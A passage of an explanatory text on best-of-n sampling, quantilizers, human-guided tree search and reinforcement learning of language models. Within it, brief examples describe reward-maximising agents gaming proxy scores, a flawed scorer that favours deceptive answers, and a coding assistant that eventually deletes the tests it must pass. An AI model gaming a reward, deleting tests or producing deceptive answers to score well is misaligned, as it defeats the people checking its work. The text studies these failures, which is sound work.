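Two samples are enough to beat Ana's score of 0.85, the highest of the three players. By about ten samples, the policy is nearly certain to pick the winning move and can barely change further, so the exact KL levels off at $\ln 2$ while the formula's value keeps rising. The win rate also levels off, at 75%, because the copy often finds the winning move with a single sample, which results in a tie.

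The formula is accurate when the samples are unlikely to repeat. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. Samples of a long essay are rarely identical, but short factual answers often are. The formula was already loose at about 20 samples when the language model Gemma 2 answered "What is the capital of France?"

One of their examples has five possible outputs. The best has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. At 100 samples the program nearly always returns the best of the four common outputs, and the exact KL is about 1.4 nats. The KL stays near that level until $n$ approaches 10,000, when the rare output starts to appear, and then climbs towards 9.2. A developer who tested with 100 samples would rarely have seen the output that the program nearly always returns at 100,000.

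### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a related method, the quantilizer, as a safer alternative to maximising a score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, which might cause a crash because its goal did not include avoiding one. A quantilizer ranks a base policy's possible actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction $q$, and picks at random from those in proportion to their original probabilities. At $q=1$ it imitates the base policy, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions the base policy might take.

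As with filtered demonstrations, each action that survives becomes $1/q$ times as likely. (An action on the boundary may keep part of its probability.) So if $c(a)$ is any cost that is never negative, such as damage that the score ignores, the expected cost is

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{b(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_b[c].$$

If human traders cause an average of \$5 of hidden damage per trade, a quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10% of their trades causes at most \$50 per trade on average. This limit holds even if nobody knows what kind of damage it is or which trades cause it.

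Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee gets a higher expected score. If a method made some action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the base policy, and all the cost came from that action, the expected cost would be more than $1/q$ times the base policy's, which breaks the guarantee. So the method can give each action $a$ a probability of at most $b(a)/q$. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score within these limits because it gives the maximum probability to the best-scoring action, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

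Best-of-n has the same cost guarantee with $n$ in place of $1/q$. At 100, the two methods compare as follows when scores don't tie:

| | Best of 100 | Top 1% quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 100 | 100 |
| Average percentile | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| KL (nats) | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Samples needed | 100 | 100 on average |

With the same worst-case protection, the quantilizer scores slightly higher, but best-of-n stays closer to the base policy on average. If the quantilizer's divergence from the base policy were also limited to 3.6 nats, its average percentile would be 98.7.

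The last row assumes that the program knows which score marks the top 1%. It can then keep drawing until a sample reaches that score, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. If the target is instead a fixed score, the bound depends on how hard that score is to reach. Suppose a coding assistant must keep trying until its program passes a set of tests. If the task is impossible and one attempt in a million deletes the tests, the assistant will eventually return that attempt. A limit of 100 attempts would keep the chance of this below one in ten thousand.

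### Where the trusted distribution comes from

All these guarantees are relative to the base policy, and MIRI says that quantilization depends strongly on how designers specify that policy. If one in a thousand of the traders' actions is disastrous, the top 1% may contain 100 times that share, or one in ten. A base policy trained on records of traders can also give a disastrous action more probability than real traders do, and selection multiplies that error. A distribution written by hand, such as random keystrokes, would be easy to specify, but almost none of its samples would be useful and nobody could say how much harm they do on average.

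The argument about harm also requires that harm never be negative, so that good side effects can't cancel bad ones. Suppose half of a doctor's routine decisions do 100 points of good and the other half do 100 points of harm, none of which the score measures. The average harm is zero, but if the harmful decisions score higher, a quantilizer that keeps the top 50% does 100 points of harm every time. MIRI describes this case as ordinary actions having very high or very low expected utility.

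Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, separates true performance into a proxy reward $U$, which the system can see, and an implicit reward $I$, which it can't. If the implicit reward is never positive and the demonstrators lose at most $k$ points of it on average, a quantilizer's true performance is at least

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

Suppose that $k=1$ and that the demonstrators average 15 points on the proxy, their top 10% average 30, and their top 1% average 40. Imitating everyone guarantees 14 points, and imitating the top 10% guarantees 20, but imitating the top 1% guarantees only −60. Narrowing the selection from 10% to 1% raises the proxy score but lowers the guarantee. Choosing $q$ well requires an estimate of a loss that nobody has measured.

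Carey also shows when quantilizing is the wrong choice. If the implicit reward can be arbitrarily good but only somewhat bad, either plain imitation or plain maximising gives the best guarantee. If it can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation gives any guarantee.

Another worry is that a system that aims only for a good enough result might hand its task to a maximiser, since that is an effective way to get one. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will rarely do this if such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution. That condition may not hold, because people do sometimes delegate to software that maximises a score.

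### When the scorer is wrong

With a flawed scorer, drawing more samples can help at first and then do harm. Suppose a language model writes good answers 10% of the time, ordinary ones 89.9% of the time and deceptive ones 0.1% of the time. Good answers are worth 1 point, ordinary ones half a point and deceptive ones nothing. The scorer gets the first two kinds right but gives deceptive answers 2 points. The best of $n$ then averages:

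| Samples | Score | True worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 1.01 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 0.37 |

The selected answer's true worth peaks at about 38 samples. By 1,000 samples, it is lower than that of a single unselected answer, although the score is still rising. The density-ratio bound holds throughout, but it permits this decline because an error with a one-in-a-thousand probability can become up to 1,000 times as likely.

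Carey tested selection with flawed scores on three simulated tasks in which people supplied the demonstrations. In each, a reinforcement learning system that maximised the proxy got a high proxy reward and did badly at the real task:

- In Mountain Car, the proxy was how far right the car was, and the maximiser parked on the right-hand hill instead of reaching the finish.
- In Hopper, the proxy was how far a one-legged robot leaned forward, and the maximiser leaned until it fell over.
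- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score, and the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce forever. The true reward subtracted a penalty for this.

Like the filtered cloning described earlier, the quantilizers were networks trained on the demonstrations with the highest proxy reward. They beat the maximisers on all three tasks. On Hopper, the quantilizer that kept the top 1% also did much better than plain imitation of every demonstration, because people who leaned further forward tended to hop further. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation, so the paper's abstract overstates the results when it says that quantilization outperforms the baselines.

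Video Pinball was also the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. Carey points out that the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, while the networks only approximated one from a limited number of demonstrations (380 for pinball). An imitator trained on a few selected games can lose more from having less data than it gains from the selection.

Even a good scorer gives diminishing returns. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) reports that in earlier experiments, reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, both for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raises that square root from 1.9 to 2.9, so a hundred times as much computing increases the improvement by only about half. Beirami and colleagues cite studies in which best-of-n had a better win rate than reinforcement learning at a given KL divergence. But if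 the same scorer is used to select the answers and to calculate the win rate, the win rate can't reveal the scorer's mistakes. In the example with deceptive answers, the win rate keeps rising as the answers get worse.

### Choosing less sharply

A program can soften the choice instead of always taking the top score. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proposes drawing $n$ outputs as before and then returning output $i$ with probability

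$$\frac{e^{r(y_i)/\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{r(y_j)/\lambda}}.$$

A very small $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large one gives a random sample from the base policy. As $n$ grows, the result approaches the policy with the best tradeoff between reward and KL, derived earlier with $\beta$ in place of $\lambda$. A developer who can draw many samples can therefore approximate that policy without further training.

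For rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence from the ideal policy to the approximation is at most

$$\frac{1}{n}\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2\lambda}\right).$$

With 100 samples and $\lambda = 0.5$, the limit is 0.014 nats, so the match is very close. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the same 100 samples give a useless limit of 55 nats, and lowering it to 0.014 would take about 400,000 samples. The program can't choose an excellent answer that never appears among its samples.

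The paper also gives an example with only three possible outputs. When $n$ is below about 50, ordinary best-of-n gets noticeably less reward in this example than the ideal policy does at the same KL. This is consistent with Gui and colleagues' finding that best-of-n is near-optimal, because they measured win rates rather than average reward and assumed a huge variety of outputs.

Like ordinary best-of-n, soft best-of-n can return only an answer it has sampled, so it is at most $n$ times as likely as the base model to give any particular answer. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this ratio is also at most $e^{1/\lambda}$, the same bound as for the ideal policy, however many samples it draws.

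Softening doesn't necessarily protect against a flawed scorer, though. In the example with deceptive answers, soft best-of-n with unlimited samples never averages more than about 0.63 points of true worth at any $\lambda$, compared with 0.95 for the best of 38. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it would make no difference if the scorer gave deceptive answers 20 points instead of 2. The exponential depends on the size of the score, so one wildly overrated answer can outweigh many sound ones. (Such extreme errors matter even more for methods whose only limit is a KL penalty.)

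### Choosing afresh at every step

The bound of $n$ holds only if the program chooses once, among complete outputs. A program can instead draw several versions of the next few words, keep the best, and continue from there. Beirami and colleagues analyse this as blockwise best-of-n, and prove that the limit on KL grows in proportion to the number of blocks, because the density ratios of the blocks multiply.

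Suppose a language model writes a 500-token answer in ten blocks of 50 tokens, choosing the best of four versions of each block. This generates 2,000 tokens, the same as writing four whole answers. Choosing the best of four whole answers can make a given answer at most four times as likely, but choosing block by block can make it up to $4^{10}$, or about a million, times as likely. For example, an answer made up of ten blocks that each have about a one-in-four chance has a one-in-a-million chance of being written without any selection. If each of those blocks has the top score, choosing block by block produces the answer 2.3% of the time, which is 23,000 times as often.

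Engineers accept this because choosing in stages is far more efficient. Suppose a policy flips 100 fair coins and earns one point for each head. The best of 100 complete sequences has 62 or 63 heads on average and takes 10,000 flips. Flipping each coin twice and keeping the better result gives an average of 75 heads and takes 200 flips. It also makes 100 heads $1.5^{100}$ times as likely as in a single ordinary sequence, or about $4 \times 10^{17}$ times. But choosing in stages requires a scorer that can predict from a partial answer how good the finished one will be.

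Quantilizers have the same difficulty, and MIRI reports that ordinary ones behave poorly in repeated games. A trading system that picks from the top 10% of human trades on each of ten days can make a particular series of trades ten billion times as likely. If the harm comes from the pattern of trades rather than any single trade, the guaranteed limit on each day's harm puts almost no limit on the total. To keep the increase in likelihood within a factor of ten over a year of 250 trading days, the system would have to pick from the top 99.1% of trades each day, which is hardly selecting. The alternative is to choose once among complete strategies for the year, each with its own rules for reacting to news, and to score them all before the first trade.

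## Search guided by a model of human play

Choosing an answer in stages requires a scorer that can judge unfinished work. This is easier in board games than in essays, because a program that knows the rules can try out a move, the opponent's reply and its own next move before playing. Looking ahead this way is called tree search. A model trained on human games can guide the search by proposing moves worth examining and estimating who is winning.

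### How the search works

With 30 legal moves per turn, looking four moves ahead already means 810,000 positions, so the program has to examine some lines and ignore the rest. Monte Carlo tree search grows its tree of positions one playout at a time. In each playout the program walks down from the current position, and at every position along the way it takes the move $a$ with the highest value of

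$$Q(a) + c\,b(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}.$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average result of the earlier playouts that took $a$, $N(a)$ is the number of those playouts, $N$ is the number of all playouts from that position, and $b(a)$ is the base policy's probability for $a$. The engineer sets the constant $c$. On the opponent's turns the program uses the same formula from the opponent's side. When the walk reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, a value network estimates the chance of winning from there, and the program includes this estimate in the average for every move on the path.

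The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that people tend to play, and it shrinks as a move gets more visits. When the search ends, the program either chooses a move with probability proportional to its visits or plays the most visited one.

Take the earlier position with a tempting pawn capture that loses the queen, cut down to three options. Players capture 50% of the time, find the right move 40% of the time and make a quiet third move 10% of the time. The value network rates the right move at 0.6 and the quiet one at 0.4. The capture fools it at first, because winning a pawn looks good, and it returns 0.7. One move deeper, with the queen gone, it returns 0.1. If $c = 1$ and untried moves start at 0.5, the first ten playouts go as follows:

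| Playout | Move tried | Estimate | Visits so far: capture, right, quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capture | 0.7 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | Capture | 0.1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 3 to 6 | Right move | 0.6 | 2, 4, 0 |
| 7 | Capture | 0.1 | 3, 4, 0 |
| 8 and 9 | Right move | 0.6 | 3, 6, 0 |
| 10 | Quiet move | 0.4 | 3, 6, 1 |

Before the third playout, the capture's average has dropped to 0.4, so its total is $0.4 + 0.5 \times 1.41/3 = 0.64$, while the right move's total is $0.5 + 0.4 \times 1.41 = 1.07$. After ten playouts, the visit counts give a policy of 30%, 60% and 10%. After a hundred, the right move has nearly 90% of the visits.

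A model that always played the most popular human move would capture every time. Search corrects this mistake even though its value network also misevaluates the position right after the capture, because the network can evaluate the position after the queen is lost, which is much easier. If the queen were lost twelve moves later, ten playouts wouldn't find the loss.

### AlphaGo

The best-known early success of this method was in Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes DeepMind's program AlphaGo. Its policy network learned from the moves of strong human players and predicted 57% of such moves in games it hadn't seen. Without search, the networks played about as well as the best existing Go programs, which simulated thousands of random games for each move.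 With search, AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, the first time a program had beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's top players, 4–1.

Search doesn't deserve all the credit for these wins. AlphaGo's value network learned from games that the program played against itself, so its judgement of positions didn't come from human results alone. For proposing moves, however, the plain imitation policy worked better than a version that reinforcement learning had made stronger. Silver and colleagues suggested that people consider a wider range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. (A later version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games at all and was stronger still.)

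### Why copies of strong players fall short of them

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, wanted a chess program that predicts what people will play. They trained nine networks, called Maia, for rating bands from 1100 to 1900, each on 12 million Lichess games between players in its band. Each network was most accurate on players rated near its own band, matching about 51% to 53% of their moves. Stockfish, an ordinary engine, matched only 33% to 41% of moves when weakened by limiting its search depth, and even the weak versions predicted strong players better than weak ones.

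Predicting strong players' moves doesn't make a network as strong as they are. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the weakest Maia networks seem to beat the players they imitate when they always choose the move they predict as most likely, another example of the voting effect. But as the players being imitated get stronger, the networks' strength rises much less. The network trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 is clearly weaker than they are, except in very fast games. In Go, networks trained to imitate top players have only reached a middling expert level on online servers.

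A perfect copy would score the same as its demonstrators on average, so these copies must be imperfect, and their errors must come in positions where mistakes do serious damage. The likely reason is that a strong player works through several lines in a difficult position, while the network does the same amount of computing for every move. Suppose a game has ten positions with a tempting mistake that the human players always avoid by calculating, and the copy makes the mistake 10% of the time in each. The copy would agree with the players on almost every move but still blunder at least once in 65% of games. The exception for very fast games fits this explanation, because people hardly have time to calculate in them either.

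### Adding search without losing the human style

Adding search to a copy might restore its strength at the cost of making its moves less human. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that just ten playouts lowered Maia's accuracy at predicting people by 5 to 10 percentage points. Jacob and colleagues looked for a way to search that keeps the human policy as an anchor. In their approach, called piKL, the program looks for the policy that maximises

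$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(a)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,b),$$

where $b$ is now specifically a model of human play. This is the earlier trade between reward and KL, with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$, applied to each decision separately. For fixed values of $Q$, the best policy is therefore proportional to $b(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$.

When $\lambda$ is very large, the penalty for departing from the human policy outweighs any possible gain, so the program just imitates. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the penalty vanishes and the program plays the move with the highest estimated value among those to which the human model gives any probability, however small. Intermediate values produce a compromise. With the true values of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.4 in the example position, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 lowers the probability of the capture from 50% to 28% and raises that of the right move from 40% to 61%. A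 $\lambda$ of 0.1 raises the right move to 96%.

In chess and Go, ordinary tree search already does something similar. Its visit counts approximately maximise the same objective with the two policies in the KL divergence swapped. The selection formula implies a $\lambda$ of about $c/\sqrt{N}$, where $c$ is the exploration constant and $N$ is the number of playouts. A larger $c$ keeps the program closer to the human policy, while a smaller $c$ or more playouts let it rely more on its own estimates. Going from 50 playouts to 5,000 divides $\lambda$ by ten unless the engineer raises $c$ to compensate.

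Jacob and colleagues gave the Maia networks, and a network they had trained on professional Go games, 50 playouts per move. These are the percentages of human moves that each predicted:

| Model and players predicted | No search | $c=5$ | $c=2$ | $c=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, players rated about 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 47.4 |
| Maia, players rated about 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 50.1 |
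| Maia, players rated about 1900 | 53.2 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| Go network, professionals | 57.8 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 57.1 |

Search improved the predictions when $c$ was suitable but made them worse when $c$ was small, which probably explains the earlier failure, since McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had used the search settings of a standard engine. With some settings, the program using search won more than 90% of games against the same network without search and still predicted people better than that network did. Jacob and colleagues didn't test the programs against people, so we can only infer how far search closes the gap to the human players.

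Search improved predictions most for strong players, and the best value of $c$ was smaller for them. Adding search to a Maia network also helped most when it was predicting players rated *above* those it had learned from. A little search seems to change a weak player's policy in roughly the way that a person's play changes as they improve.

### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players write orders for their armies and fleets in secret, then reveal them all at once. A player can support someone else's attack, and hardly anyone wins without this help. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

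Ordinary tree search doesn't work here, because the value of an order depends on orders that nobody has revealed yet. Jacob and colleagues' program takes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player from a human model and then simulates the turn many times. In each round it draws orders for everyone and updates the average value of each option. It then sets each player's policy for the next round in proportion to

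$$\exp\left(\frac{Q(a) + \lambda \ln b(a)}{\kappa + \lambda}\right),$$

where $\kappa$ is a temperature that shrinks as the rounds go on. Once it is close to zero, what remains is $b(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$, except that the values now take account of what the other players are likely to do.

At $\lambda = 0.1$, the program predicted human orders about as well as plain imitation and scored 1.4 times as much in games against six copies of the imitator. At $\lambda = 0.001$, it scored about 5% more than searches with no anchor and predicted human orders about 6% more accurately. In a mixed pool of eight agents, the $\lambda = 0.001$ version averaged 32.9% of the points, the best search with no anchor 31.3%, and the imitator 7.9%. The first two averages each have a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so the 1.6-point lead is suggestive but not conclusive.

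A penalty for unusual play can raise the score in Diplomacy because even a brilliant plan fails if it relies on help from a neighbour who doesn't understand the signal, whereas a better move in chess is better against anyone. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) compare this to language in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, since two programs that invent a way of communicating from scratch almost certainly won't arrive at English.

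The agent Diplodocus combines this search with self-play training. It assumes that each other player has a $\lambda$ between 0.0001 and 0.1. Players with a high $\lambda$ stay close to typical human play, while those with a low one play mainly to maximize their expected score. For its own orders, Diplodocus uses 0.0001, the lowest value in that range, except on the first turn, when it uses 0.01 to make its openings more varied and more like people's.

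Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. An equal share of the points would be 14.3%. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, the results included:

| Participant | Games | Average score | Rank by rating |
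|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% | 1 |
| Highest-rated human | 13 | 25% | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% | 3 |
| Agent trained to exploit imitators | 50 | 23% | 6 |
| DORA, trained by self-play without human data | 50 | 13% | 32 |

The agents' average scores have standard errors of three or four points, and Bakhtin and colleagues say the results don't conclusively show Diplodocus to be better than the best humans. DORA's low score is more informative, since an earlier version of the same method was superhuman at two-player Diplomacy. Three expert players also judged the agents' games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

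Meta's next agent, Cicero, played the full game, including conversation. It combined this kind of planning with a language model that wrote its messages. Meta reported in 2022 that, across 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

### Playing at a chosen strength

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a chess program built as a sparring partner that plays like a person of a given rating, which is hardest at high ratings. Allie was trained on 91 million fast games from Lichess, with both players' ratings placed before the moves of each game. For each position, the network predicts the next move, how long a person would think about it and who will win. Its training used no chess engine or self-play, so Allie is a cleaner test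 than AlphaGo of what search can achieve with a model trained only on human games.

The thinking time sets the amount of search. Allie runs more playouts where a person would probably stop and think, and few or none where a person would move at once. Over several weeks it played on Lichess in several versions, and together with a Maia program for comparison these played 7,483 games against 2,412 people. The last two columns give the rating at which each version performed against opponents of the rating shown:

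| Version of Allie | Average gap from opponents' rating | Against 1100 | Against 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples moves as it learned them | 127 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Always plays the likeliest move of a 2500-rated player | 328 | 1799 | 2260 |
| 50 playouts for every move | 80 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Playouts by thinking time, 50 on average | 49 | 1196 | 2528 |

A rating of 2500 is higher than the ratings of 99.6% of Lichess players. Plain imitation fell 364 points short of it, and always taking the most likely move recovered only about a third of the gap. So random slips, which voting would remove, don't explain most of the copy's weakness at this level. Fifty playouts spread evenly recovered half the gap, and the same number concentrated on difficult positions recovered all of it. One would expect this difference if the copy loses games at a few critical moments.

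Search brought Allie up to the level of strong human players, but these results don't show that it surpassed them. By the usual measure, Allie kept its human style, matching 55.9% of human moves with search and 55.7% without. Some players still complained about blunders late in the game and about long pauses where only one move made sense. They knew they were facing a bot, which makes their impressions hard to interpret.

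Better networks have since improved prediction more than Allie's search did. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced a network that treats each of the 64 squares as a token and adjusts its attention to the way the pieces move. (It is unrelated to the ChessFormer models trained on weak players' games.) The paper's model of human play, Maia-3, matched 57.1% of moves on Allie's test positions without any search and with less than a quarter as many parameters as Allie. This result doesn't show whether Maia-3 could play evenly with a 2500-rated player, because it measures only prediction.

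In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) asked where search still helps once the model of human play is this good. Matilda takes Maia-3's sixteen most likely moves, scores them with Stockfish, and trains a small network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities using the scores. For players rated 2500 to 2600, it raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 62.4% to 62.5%. For those above 3000, it raised the share from 61.1% to 68.4%, with a small part of the gain coming from information about each player's style. The engine scores helped most when Maia-3's most likely move was a tactical mistake that the player avoided.

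Some elite accounts may secretly use engines, which would make an engine a good predictor of their moves. Carlson removed accounts that Lichess had marked as bots or flagged for breaking its rules, which had supplied more than three-quarters of the raw data for players rated above 3000. Undetected cheats may remain, and the top group has only 105 players. Go provides better evidence, because search improved predictions of professionals' moves about as much in 2014–15, before strong Go programs existed, as in 2025. Search made no real difference for amateurs. Carlson concludes that the engine supplies the calculation experts do, which a network trained to recognise their moves can't do.

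### What the penalty limits

Jacob and colleagues prove that, after many rounds of piKL, the KL divergence of each decision from the human model is at most about $D/\lambda$, where $D$ is the largest possible reward. With scores between 0 and 1, this limit is 10 nats at $\lambda = 0.1$. At the setting Diplodocus uses for its own orders, it is 10,000 nats, which is too large to restrict its play in practice. Diplodocus needs its human model mainly to predict the other players.

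As the example with Ana, Ben and Carl showed, a penalty of this kind does not cap performance. It also applies to one decision at a time, so the changes can still multiply over a whole game.

The swapped divergence in tree search restrains rare moves even less. Suppose one player in a thousand would make a certain move, its estimated value is 0.3 above that of every alternative, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The piKL formula plays it 2% of the time. The objective that visit counts approximate would play it about 67% of the time, because it mainly penalises dropping moves that people make and hardly penalises adding moves they rarely make. Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form of the penalty wasn't critical in their experiments, but those measured typical moves. With few playouts, the search usually won't select such a rare move because it hasn't tried it. If $c$ is 1 and the move starts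 out looking 0.1 worse than the best one, the program won't try it until it has run about 10,000 playouts.

Whether play stays humanlike as it gets stronger depends on where the extra strength comes from. If several moves are equally good, the formula preserves the proportions in which people choose them, so a program can play as a person would through most of a game and depart from that only where a mistake would be serious. That can turn losses into wins while barely changing the share of moves that match. The matching score is therefore a crude measure, because it counts only how often the program's top-ranked move is the one a person played, not whether the other 45% of its choices are ones a person might have made. Jacob and colleagues partly address this by showing that, after some adjustment of the visit counts, search also improved the probabilities given to people's moves. If a program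 is stronger than every living player, there are no records of how a person that strong would play.

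## What reinforcement learning adds to an imitation-trained model

Reinforcement learning improves the policy itself, whereas search uses the policy as a guide without changing it and so has to be repeated before every move. In reinforcement learning, a program samples outputs from the imitation-trained policy, scores them, and adjusts the network so that high-scoring outputs become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. It then repeats the process with the adjusted policy, often thousands of times.

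In the chess position, the perfect copy averages 0.65, so the winning move has an advantage of +0.35, the drawing move −0.15 and the losing move −0.65. One round might change their probabilities from 50%, 30% and 20% to 55%, 28% and 17%, which raises the average to 0.69. The next round compares moves with this higher average. The score doesn't depend on what people played, so the loop can continue until the policy always wins.

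### One update on eight answers

For language models, the scorer is often a verifier, such as a program that compares the last line of a maths solution with the known answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes a widely used version of the loop in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) because it compares each answer with others to the same question. The model writes a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and answer $i$ gets the advantage

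$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a maths problem and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Other results give:

| Right answers out of eight | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
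|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If only one of the model's eight answers to a problem is right, that answer gets seven times the weight of each wrong answer. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The program then adjusts the network to increase

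$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big),$$

usually minus a KL penalty. Here $\rho_i$ is how many times likelier answer $i$ is under the new policy than under the policy that wrote it, and "clip" keeps that ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the program gains nothing by making a right answer more than 1.2 times as likely. This stops one small batch from changing the model too much, but it doesn't limit the total change, because the next round starts from the new policy. A hundred increases of 1.2 times multiply to about 80 million.

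Every token in an answer gets the same credit. If a right answer contains unnecessary steps, the update makes those steps more likely too. Over many answers, the useful steps should still gain more probability, because they appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones.

### Why the imitation start matters

A model that never succeeds gives the loop nothing to reinforce. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, calculate how often a group is useful. If each answer is right with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers is

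$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G.$$

When reinforcement learning scores each answer against the others in its group, the model learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If each answer is right with probability $p$, the chance that a group of eight contains both is 99% when $p$ is one half, 57% when it is 10%, and 8% when it is 1%. At one in a million, the model would learn from only about one group in 125,000. A network with random settings would write random tokens, and its chance of producing a correct proof would be far lower than one in a million. Imitating people raises the chance of success to a level where reinforcement learning can work.

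Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues described AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). They first trained a network to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. With this training alone, it reached a rating of about 3,700, above 84% of ranked players but near the bottom of the group it had learned from, whose ratings began at 3,500. Reinforcement learning against a large pool of other versions of itself then raised its rating to between 5,835 and 6,275, depending on which of the game's three races it played. That placed it above 99.8% of ranked players, though the games behind that rating don't show that it was better than the best professional.

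AlphaStar's training games came from self-play, so its opponents improved with it. OpenAI's *Video PreTraining* (2022) used a task without opponents. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues wanted a program to make a diamond pickaxe in the building game Minecraft. Making one takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions. They paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their key presses, and used the recordings to train a network to infer key presses from video. That network labelled 70,000 hours of online video, which became the training data for behavioural cloning.

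Reinforcement learning then rewarded the program for each item on the way to the pickaxe. Starting from the policy cloned from human videos, the program learned to make the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games and collected the earlier items about as often as people did. A program trained with the same rewards from random settings earned almost none of them and never learned to collect logs, the first step.

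### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek tested how far the same loop could take a language model whose only worked examples of reasoning were those in its pretraining text. Its researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning might hold a model back. They applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A rule-based program checked whether the final answer was correct and in the required format. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to score these answers because, in its experience, models learn to exploit such a scorer's mistakes.

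On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Voting over several answers raised it to 86.7%. Both final scores are well above the average human competitor's, though beating the average competitor is the lowest of the four standards for exceeding people. The model's answers also became much longer. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point in training it began using the word "wait" much more often.

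The model also mixed English and Chinese, both present in its pretraining text, within a single chain of reasoning. People almost always write out a solution in one language, but the model lost this habit because its reward did not depend on whether anyone could read the reasoning. For a later model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning more readable and slightly lowered performance.

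### The case for sharpening

A rise from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that training taught the model to solve new problems, or that it made the model succeed more often on problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ samples, before and after training.

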